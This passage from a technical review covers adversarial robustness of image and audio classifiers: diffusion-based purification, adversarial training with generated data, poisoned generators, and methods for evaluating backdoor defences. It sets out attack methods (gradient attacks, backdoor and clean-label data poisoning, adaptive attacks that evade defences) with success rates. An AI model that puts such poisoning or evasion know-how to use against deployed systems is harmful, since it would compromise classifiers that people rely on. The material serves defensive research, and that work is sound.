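with no second network competing against it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion-based defence for images. GANs are still useful for purifying training sets, as PureVQ-GAN showed, but those tests involved poisoned training data and not adversarial inputs.

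As with PureGen, the main difficulty is choosing how strongly to purify. *NADD* (2026) defines a purification error as a case where too much noise changes an input's class, and illustrates it with data clustered around 1 and −1. A point that starts at 1 may receive so much noise that the model returns it to −1, much as a handwritten 7 might come back as a 1. The noise pushes a point that starts at 1 below zero 0.1% of the time when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, and 16% of the time when it is 0.5.

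### Lower figures on re-evaluation

Diffusion purifiers were hard to test because computing gradients through every denoising step took more memory than researchers usually had. Many tests used a shortcut that treats the purifier as if it returned each image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is a fair approximation for blurring or JPEG compression, which change an image little, but a poor one for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. The resulting attacks are weak, so these tests overstate how well the purifier protects the system.

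Lee and Kim (2023) measured how much difference this made in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. DiffPure was 81.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 when they used the shortcut and 46.8% when they used better gradients. The method DiffPure's developers had used was more careful than the shortcut but still gave 74.4%. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

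The table compares earlier and later results on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to about 8 steps. The later figures come from Athalye and colleagues for PixelDefend, from Lee and Kim for the score-based method, and from Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, for DiffPure.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 9% |
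| Score-based purification | 86% | 70% | 33% |
| DiffPure | 89% | 71% | 47% |

A third re-evaluation of DiffPure, in *ADBM* (2024), gave 45.8%. Three teams have now found nearly the same figure, which makes it more credible than the original, though a better attack could still lower it. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, Kang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one classifier protected by DiffPure from 40.9% to 28.1%.

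In these results, diffusion purification performs worse than the best adversarial training. Yoon and colleagues list an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with 89.5% clean accuracy and 64.1% accuracy under attack. Purification is therefore most useful when the defender cannot retrain the classifier or does not know what kind of alteration to expect.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restore the original image. More often, they weaken the attack by smoothing the attacker's changes or pushing them in a consistent direction.

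Purifiers for text have had less testing. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* reports that no published adaptive attack has broken the two main diffusion-based ones, DiffuseDef and MaskPure, and describes this as a gap in the research. Given what happened with images, the lack of a successful published attack is not evidence that they are secure.

### Reducing the cost

In experiments by Lee and Kim, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added more noise during purification. Kang and colleagues found that a moderate amount of noise gave the best accuracy under attack, because too little made the purifier easier to attack and too much caused too many classification errors by itself.

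A defender who can accept about 41% accuracy under attack can avoid most of the computation by using fewer denoising steps. In the tests in *ADBM*, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 10 reduced DiffPure's clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 41.0%. With DDIM, a sampling method designed for fewer steps, the same cut reduced clean accuracy only from 93.5% to 92.2%, and accuracy under attack stayed at about 41%.

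The strength of purification can also vary from one input to the next. Adaptive PixelDefend leaves an image alone if it already looks probable enough, but its developers set the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a more recent method, sample-specific noise injection, which uses the size of a diffusion model's score to choose how much noise to add to each input.

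### Purifying sound only when a detector sees need

Audio deepfake detectors classify speech as genuine or artificial. An attacker can add a faint disturbance to a fake recording so that the detector accepts it. Purification is risky here because it can also remove the small flaws that reveal fake speech. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, presented a method called DGAP that applies strong purification only to suspicious recordings:

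1. Purify a copy of the recording $v$ lightly, giving $\hat v$.
2. Compute how far the detector's "genuine" score falls, $d = s(v) - s(\hat v)$.
3. If $d$ is above a threshold, purify the original recording strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, classify the original.

The method relies on adversarial disturbances being fragile. Light purification should barely change the score of an ordinary recording, but should sharply lower the score of a fake that passes only because of a disturbance. The threshold is $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of $d$ for unattacked recordings. If $\mu$ is 0.1, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 2, the threshold is 0.5. A recording whose score falls from 3.0 to −1.0 would then receive strong purification, but one whose score falls from 3.0 to 2.8 would not.

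The diffusion model works on spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time. Kayhan and Yan trained it on both genuine and fake speech so that it would not make fake speech sound genuine.

They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. The error rates under attack are averages over three attacks in which the attacker knew the detector but not the defence.

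| Detector | Defence | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | None | 1.2% | 52.6% |
| AASIST | DiffPure | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| AASIST | DGAP | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | None | 1.3% | 22.7% |
| RawGAT-ST | DiffPure | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| RawGAT-ST | DGAP | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | None | 2.2% | 48.7% |
| Res-TSSDNet | DiffPure | 4.5% | 25.2% |
| Res-TSSDNet | DGAP | 2.8% | 18.8% |

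A separate comparison shows that strong purification must be selective to be usable. On development data for AASIST, purifying every recording at DGAP's strong level gave an error of 6.3% without an attack and 24.4% under one of the attacks. Purifying only the flagged recordings at that level gave 2.3% and 9.3%.

DGAP did much worse against an adaptive attacker, who designed the disturbance to get past both the detector and the threshold. It flagged about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with at least 90% before. Its error was 25.0% on AASIST and 13.3% on RawGAT-ST, compared with 26.7% and 14.2% for DiffPure. The test had only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so the difference on RawGAT-ST amounts to about one recording of each kind. On AASIST, rounding the sound values to coarser levels did better than either method, with an error of 16.7%, but it raised the error without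 an attack from zero to 3.3%.

Even these figures may be too favourable to DGAP. Kayhan and Yan used the shortcut that treats the purifier as if it changed nothing, which Lee and Kim had found weak against diffusion models. Because each round of improving the attack required running the whole defence several times, Kayhan and Yan gave the attacker 20 rounds, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's experiments. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage.

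Every recording needs light purification, which took 6 to 9 seconds on a high-end graphics card. Strong purification took another 24 to 45 seconds. Ordinary recordings averaged 8 to 15 seconds, including occasional false alarms, and attacked ones averaged 31 to 52 seconds. That may be acceptable for checking a disputed recording, but it is too slow for screening live calls.

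## Training on generated attacks and generated data

Unlike purification, adversarial training changes the classifier, and in the results above it was more robust to attack. Developers have used generative models in this training both to alter images and to create extra images for an ordinary attack to alter. The extra images have helped much more so far.

### The search inside adversarial training

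The min-max objective given earlier calls for the most damaging permitted change to every training image. Finding it exactly would take too long, so developers approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

It moves every pixel by the full limit $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss $L$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

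$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ means that any pixel that has moved past the limit is moved back to it. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels and the loss is highest when a certain pixel is 3 levels brighter. The single-step method moves the pixel by 8 and overshoots. PGD with steps of 2 moves it to +2, then +4, then back to +2, so it stays near the peak.

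Each step in the search for an attack needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how much this training helps. It tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, which in the main CIFAR-10 table can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. An ordinary classifier in the table has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under these attacks, of zero. The PGD-trained model from the 2017 paper has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

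### A network that makes the attacks

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the gradient step with a generator. Training repeats three steps:

1. For each image $x$, compute the gradient $\Delta$ of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$.
2. Feed $\Delta$ to the generator, which outputs a change $G(\Delta)$ to the image, and adjust the generator to lower its loss.
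3. Train the classifier on the original and changed images, with equal weight and correct labels.

The generator's loss is

$$F_y\big(x + G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\lVert G(\Delta) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $F_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The second term keeps the change small. If the classifier gives the original image a probability of 0.9, making no change costs the generator 0.9. With $c = 0.1$, a change with a squared length of 2 that lowers the probability to 0.3 costs only $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. If $c$ is too low, the generator makes huge changes, and if it is too high, it makes none.

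This training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.48% to 80.33%, compared with 78.12% for training with the fast gradient sign method. The classifier was deliberately small, so it had plenty of room to improve. The training also made the classifier more resistant to attacks than the fast gradient sign method did, but Lee and colleagues tested only single-step attacks, and a classifier that withstands those can still fail against PGD.

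The generator's attacks may also have been weak. Lee and colleagues argue that the generator can stay close to optimal if the classifier changes slowly, yet they set the generator's learning rate to a thousandth of the classifier's. Their method took three to four times as long as training with the fast gradient method, so it was probably not much faster than training with a ten-step search.

In *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against several kinds of generator, then attacked them with up to 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy stayed at around 45% with the usual limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value. Generators that received the classifier's gradient produced more robust classifiers than those that received only the image. However, as the limit rose, PGD reduced the accuracy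 of these classifiers more than the single-step attack did, and all of the classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one.

A generator is a single function that has to work on every image, and its training rewards any change that fools the current classifier, so it may settle on a few kinds of change, similar to mode collapse. The classifier learns to withstand those changes, but an attacker who searches separately on each image can find others. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) argues for generators on the grounds that multi-step gradient attacks also lack variety and a generator could explore more widely.

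Results on RobustBench give that argument little support. The model from *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019) has a robust accuracy of 34.95%, about 9 points below the PGD-trained model from 2017, although it also uses a much smaller network. LAS-AT, a later method, keeps the PGD attack and learns how to run it. It reached 57.61% with a very large network.

### Rob-GAN: more images to attack

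In *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018), PGD makes the attacks and the generator only supplies extra images. Liu and Hsieh had noticed that adversarial training made a network hard to fool near its training images but much easier to fool near new ones. They reasoned that a generator could fill in the space between the training images. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a conditional GAN whose discriminator also predicts each image's class. Alter the real images with PGD before the discriminator receives them.
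2. Keep the part of the discriminator that predicts classes, and train it further on real and generated images, both altered with PGD.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose from 29.6% with ordinary adversarial training to 36.4%. On downscaled photographs from 143 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy rose from 20.1% to 32.4%, and accuracy under the strongest attack reported rose from 8.3% to 13.7%. PGD was the only attack in these tests, so accuracy under AutoAttack might be lower.

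### Comparing kinds of generator

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, separated the two stages completely. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier $f_0$ on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated new images in advance, and used $f_0$ to label them. They then trained a robust classifier $f_\theta$ on both sets:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\delta \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_\delta \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),\, f_0(\tilde x)\big)\Big].$$

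Here $\tilde x$ is a generated image, $\delta$ is a permitted change, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between real and generated images. The table compares five sources of a million extra images, with the same network design.

| Source of extra images | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.37% |
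| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, also a GAN | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.73% |

FID is a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones, and lower is better. For the next column, Gowal and colleagues found each generated image's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, each group would contain a third of these neighbours. A high figure for the generated group means the generated images resemble each other too much or lie far from the real ones.

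StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but improved robustness less, so FID alone is not enough to choose a generator. Even the images from the normal distribution, which were only coloured blurs, helped slightly. Gowal and colleagues explain that extra images must be varied and differ from the training set. Standard ways of enlarging a dataset, such as blending two photographs, produce images too close to the originals.

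The labels did not have to be perfect either. When an ordinary classifier with only 74.47% accuracy labelled the diffusion images, training on them still gave a robust accuracy of 58.15%. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose from 44.44% to 45.30%.

### Better diffusion models and the leaderboard

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) keeps almost the same training method but uses a newer diffusion model. This model generates images of a requested class, so labeling them doesn't require a separate classifier. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 results from each stage of this work.

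| Model | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model without extra data | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first three models have the same network design, and the last is larger. The later models also trained for longer, so the generated images do not account for the whole improvement. The comparison of generators above is a fairer measure of the images' effect, since the gain of about 6 points came from adding them to the training of a single network design.

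Better generated images can partly make up for having fewer of them. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% robust accuracy with a smaller network and one million images, nearly matching the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues got with 100 million. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' largest model raised the best robust accuracy without outside data from 34.64% to 42.67%.

In April 2026, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. All of the top ten entries used generated images for at least one component. The best entry that used no generated or extra real images had a robust accuracy of 58.09%, and the best that used extra real images but no generated ones had 66.56%. The model by Wang and colleagues still led the CIFAR-100 table. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review from October, still gives about 74% as the best CIFAR-10 result.

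Robustness rankings depend on how well the attack suits the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the MeanSparse model first for robustness on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because a different attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

Progress from adding more images has slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Part of the remaining gap comes from attacked test images that no longer match their labels. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong, and often could not name the correct class either. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed what their labels said.

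*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using a diffusion model's internal features as a training signal, in addition to its generated images, raised clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

### Rare attacks in network traffic

Generated data can improve a security system without making it robust. An intrusion detector classifies network connections as normal or as a type of attack, and the most serious attacks may be very rare in its training data. Suppose only 50 of 100,000 connections show a user trying to gain administrator rights. A detector that never reports this attack could still be 99.95% accurate. The developer could train a conditional GAN on this data and generate 4,950 more examples of the rare class.

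Suppose the new detector then finds 28 of 40 rare attacks in a test set, up from 10. This shows that a better-balanced dataset helped the detector recognise attacks like those it had already seen, but not that the detector is robust, because nobody altered the 40 attacks to avoid detection. To test robustness, the developer would have to alter the attacks without breaking them, such as by changing the timing of the traffic, and compare the two detectors again.

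Even the claim about balance needs two further checks. The first is to test whether giving the 50 real examples more weight works as well, since a GAN trained on so few examples may do little more than copy them. The second is to count false alarms. If these rise from 25 to 500 among 50,000 normal connections, the share of correct alerts falls from 29% to 5%.

### Accuracy, cost and other kinds of change

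Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (with the 8-step limit), 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are partly estimates, because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. Generated data has reduced this loss in accuracy, as the rising clean accuracy in the table above shows, but has not removed it. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

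Generating the images also takes computation. At about 20 denoising steps each, 300 million images require six billion steps. Training the leading model on them took more than $10^{21}$ operations, even though it only sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. Wang and colleagues kept each pass through the data at 50,000 images by replacing real images with generated ones, but their best model needed 2,000 passes. A defender with a modest budget could start with one million images and a smaller network.

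The protection is also specific to the kinds of change used in training. With a limit of 8 steps per pixel, the classifier never trains against a change that turns one black pixel grey, however harmless that change looks. RobustBench has separate tables for limits on the change to each pixel and limits on the total size of a change. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet classifiers against small changes to every pixel and tested them on two kinds of change not used in training. How well the protection carried over depended partly on the design of the network's first layers.

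### Poisoned generators

A generator can pass on poison from its own training data. In the scanner example, 5% of the pictures labelled 0 had a white square in the corner. A generator that matched this data perfectly would put the square on 5% of its 0s. If it made 50 million digits, including five million 0s, about 250,000 of the 0s would have the square. Removing the poisoned originals afterwards would not remove these generated pictures.

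The labels on generated images can also be poisoned. Gowal and colleagues label these images with an ordinary classifier trained on the same data. If that classifier has a backdoor, it may classify a generated image of a 7 with a square as a 0, which adds a new poisoned example to the robust classifier's training data.

In *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks*, Rudavskyy and Miri (2022) tested whether an attacker could damage a GAN's output by altering 10% or 20% of its training images. They tested four kinds of GAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The poisoned images were either crude fakes altered so that a discriminator would rate them as real, or genuine images altered so that it would rate them as fake.

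The attack clearly worsened the output in 13 of 32 combinations. Only the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty was vulnerable in all of its tests, despite its more stable training. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack on this GAN also got past a filter based on Defense-GAN.

Rudavskyy and Miri's lower limit of 10% should not reassure a defender worried about backdoors, even though an attacker would rarely control that much of a well-managed dataset. They measured image quality, using FID, and did not train a classifier on the output. A backdoor needs far less poison and might hardly affect FID.

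Defenders should therefore screen the generator's training data before using it, and record which data they used. If they find poison later, they should discard the generated images and retrain both the generator and any classifier that labelled its output. They should be equally careful with generated datasets that other developers publish, since the images are only as trustworthy as the generator's training data.

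## Testing whether a defence works

The people who design a defence usually also choose the attacks, datasets and settings for testing it. *SoK*, a November 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examines how thorough these tests are. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defences published at nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025.

| Practice | Share of defences |
|---|---|
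| Tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Considered an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Reported running time | About 5% |
| Measured how well hidden the attack was | 5% (9 of 183) |
| Released code | About 80% |

The first figure is slightly uncertain because the review has "only on" these datasets in its conclusion but "on" in its introduction. Fewer than half of the defences came with a figure for clean accuracy. The five most popular test attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

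Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 defences. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design, at poisoning rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

### Measure the attack without the defence

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attack was already failing without it. The table gives the range of success rates that Abad and colleagues measured across the four networks with no defence.

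| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a visible patch) | 100% | 97–99% | 80–83% |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 100% | 37–99% | 85–91% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 54–100% | 34–48% | 48–68% |
| AdvDoor (one adversarial pattern for all images) | 3–6% | 96–100% | Under 0.1% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | Under 0.2% | 47–84% | 0.2–1.7% |

The Narcissus attack hardly worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, so only the CIFAR-100 experiments can show whether a defence stops it. Even poisoning every image in one ImageNet-1K class affects only about 0.1% of the dataset.

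Ordinary training choices can also weaken an attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated four attacks in their original settings, then changed one setting at a time. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, as most developers do anyway, cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. The success rate of Hidden Trigger, a clean-label backdoor, fell from 69% to 18% when the network was a ResNet-18 instead of an older design.

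The undefended model should have the same network, training algorithm and image alterations, such as flips and crops, as the defended one. Otherwise, some of the apparent protection may come from the alterations rather than the defence.

### Run the defence on clean data

Most defenders do not know whether their data are poisoned, so they need to know how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. The next table gives averages for six defences on CIFAR-100. With no defence and no poison, the average clean accuracy was 79.9%.

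| Defence | Clean accuracy with no attack | Attack success at 0.5% poisoning | At 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69% | 41% | 64% | 80% | 95% |
| Compatibility clustering | 69% | 56% | 66% | 80% | 95% |
| Meta-Sift | 13% | 8% | 23% | 48% | 68% |
| I-BAU | 40% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| NAD | 68% | 32% | 33% | 21% | 25% |
| PDB | 72% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 21% |

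Compatibility clustering screens the data before training. NAD repairs a finished model by training it to imitate a cleaner one, and PDB plants a harmless backdoor to counteract the attacker's.

Every defence in the table reduced accuracy on clean data. Spectral signatures lowered it by about 11 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the method removes training examples from every class. I-BAU halved the accuracy, so a defender would need strong evidence of an attack before using it with these settings.

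### Vary the poisoning rate

With spectral signatures screening the data, the attack success rate rose from 41% to 95% as the poisoning rate increased. This rise may be due to the attacks, which get stronger with more poison. The review does not give the undefended success rate at each poisoning rate, so its results cannot show whether the defence also became less effective. The undefended rate on CIFAR-100, averaged over all attacks and networks, was about 74%. The four success rates with spectral signatures average 70%, so the method seems to have prevented little of the harm.

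The mix of attacks changes too. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, or 1% of the dataset, so a clean-label attack on one class cannot poison more than that. The averages at 5% and 20% therefore exclude Narcissus, which may be why NAD and PDB appear to do better against larger attacks.

Small classes also make these rates more extreme than they sound. If a dirty-label attacker gives all the poisoned images the same label, a rate of 0.5% adds 250 of them to a class with 500 clean ones. At a rate of 1%, half of the class is poisoned, and at 20%, about 95% of it is. Spectral signatures and Meta-Sift both look for a poisoned minority, so neither is likely to work at the higher rates.

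Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset, even when the percentage of poisoned images stayed the same. A test report should therefore give the number of poisoned images and their share of the attacked class, as well as the overall poisoning rate. A test should also include classes of unequal size, which Lin and colleagues found make detection harder.

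### Use more than one dataset and network

Meta-Sift, which selects a subset of the data that is probably clean, had the most uneven results. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only defence that worked well. Clean accuracy was about 71%, slightly above the undefended average, and the attack success rate was at most 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell to about 12%, possibly because Meta-Sift keeps only a small part of the data, which leaves very few images in each class.

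The ImageNet-1K result is surprising because Meta-Sift normally needs a clean majority. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 6,400 images with the attacker's label would outnumber the roughly 1,300 clean images in that class. A defender should repeat the test before relying on the result.

Attack success rate has to be read together with clean accuracy, because a model that puts every image in the same class has an attack success rate of zero if that class isn't the attacker's target. NAD and PDB gave the best balance of accuracy and protection on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB produced no result. I-BAU kept the attack success rate below 5% on ImageNet-1K, but its clean accuracy was only 1% to 2%.

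The same problem affects a score that Abad and colleagues propose for consistency. For each experiment, they take the attack success rates $A_1, \dots, A_k$ on $k$ datasets, with average $\bar{A}$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |A_i - \bar{A}|.$$

They then average this over all experiments. Rates of 10%, 40% and 70% give a score of 20 percentage points, and identical rates give zero. Three defences scored close to zero: I-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. But on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and Trap and Replace had very low accuracy, and PDB had no result.

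Results also varied between networks. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace lowered the average attack success rate to about 7% on one convolutional network, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. Testing several versions of the same design would not have revealed this difference.

### Choose attacks that hide in different ways

An attack may be hard to detect in the pixels, in the network's features or in its parameters. WaNet, for example, warps images in a way that is hard to see but easier to detect in the features, while other attacks have visible triggers but are hard to detect in the features. Three attacks that are hard to detect in different places are therefore a better test of a defence than ten that differ only in the patch they use as a trigger.

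Tests should include simple attacks, because a defence against difficult attacks may fail on an easy one. On CIFAR-100, BadNets, the oldest and most visible of the five attacks, still succeeded 93.8% of the time after compatibility clustering.

Clean-label poisoning was harder to stop. Spectral signatures left many Narcissus backdoors working on CIFAR-100. Meta-Sift and the repair method AIBD stopped them but reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace was the most usable compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

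Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse separately because it looks for backdoored models instead of poisoned images. They ran it and two similar methods on ten poisoned models. The methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on different networks, but Narcissus evaded them. Ten models allow only a rough estimate of the detection rate, since a method that caught all ten could plausibly have a true rate as low as 74%.

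Newer attacks can defeat even detectors designed for this kind of poison. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented in May, describes a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, neither Beatrix nor PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector for clean-label backdoors, could separate the attack's poisoned images from clean ones.

### Repeat the runs and record the time

Training involves random choices, so the result of a single run may be unrepresentative. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, with BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

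In their undefended results on ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18 trained on clean data was 57.7% accurate, while those trained on poisoned data averaged between 63.8% and 65.2%. Poison is unlikely to have improved the network by 6 points or more. The gap probably comes from variation between runs or a problem with one of them, and a defence compared with the lower figure would look better than it should.

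The number of runs matters most for targeted poisoning, where each attack on one chosen image either works or fails. If the true success rate is $p$, the standard error after $n$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per attack, which gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for a success rate of 92%. With ten trials and a success rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large to tell most defences apart.

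Running time can rule out a defence. The 2,798 experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Compatibility clustering, PDB and AIBD exceeded a ten-hour limit, and the review has no ImageNet-1K results for them. Other runs on that dataset timed out after 10 or 24 hours or failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

Failed runs can also distort averages. If a defence times out on the largest networks, its average covers only the smaller ones. A fair comparison uses only the set-ups that every defence completed and lists the failures separately. It should include each defence's running time on clean data, because some defences took longer when there was no backdoor to find.

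### How far the review's results apply

Abad and colleagues tested only a small fraction of the 183 defences, all on image classifiers. They chose defences with public code that they could run, and left out journals and all but nine conferences. The review is therefore good evidence that results often fail to carry over from one setting to another, but it cannot be used to rank all the defences in the field.

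They also used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some defences perform worse than they could. A developer who adjusted I-BAU for ImageNet-1K might avoid the collapse in accuracy. But adjusting a defence against an unknown attack is difficult, so the default results still matter to anyone who plans to use the published code unchanged.

None of the five attacks was tailored to the defence it faced, so a defence that did well in these experiments could still fail against an adaptive attacker.

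### Test against an attacker who knows the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, they need to test it against a new attack. Otherwise they are like a developer who keeps adjusting a model to do well on the same test set.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for testing defences. Its advice concerns adversarial examples, but most of it also applies to poisoning. Designers should first state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, so that others can try to disprove their claims. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret, such as fresh random noise for each input, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's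 outputs.

Random testing cannot replace deliberate attacks on a defence, because an attacker can search for failures directly. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Running standard attacks with default settings is also not enough, because the designers of those attacks tuned them to defeat earlier defences.

For a detector of poisoned data, a test could follow these steps:

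1. Fix every part of the defence, including the rule for setting the cut-off.
2. Identify what the detector relies on, such as a shift in the average features of poisoned points.
3. Design poison that reduces this difference, starting with the simplest change that might work.
4. Train an undefended model on the new poison to confirm that the attack still succeeds.
5. Apply the defence, retrain, and measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy.
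6. Use the results to improve the attack, and repeat from step 3.

The fourth step guards against counting a ruined attack as a success for the defence, which was a problem in some adaptive tests of Meta-Sift. The process is slow because each attempt requires training at least two models, whereas an attacker who alters inputs can make many attempts on a single trained model.

Even designers who try an adaptive attack often make it too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 published defences, almost all of which had already been through some adaptive testing. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. The designers of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

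Designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and often targeted only one or two parts of a complicated defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, so a test should measure each part separately.

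Results can contain signs that an attack is not working properly. One sign, described earlier for Defense-GAN, is that an attacker with less knowledge does better than one with more. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes another in the published tests of Sabre, a defence whose accuracy was higher under a 100-step attack than under a single-step one, although a longer search should do at least as much damage. The same tests put the accuracy of adversarial training, the main method for comparison, at 30%, when the correct figure was above 90%.

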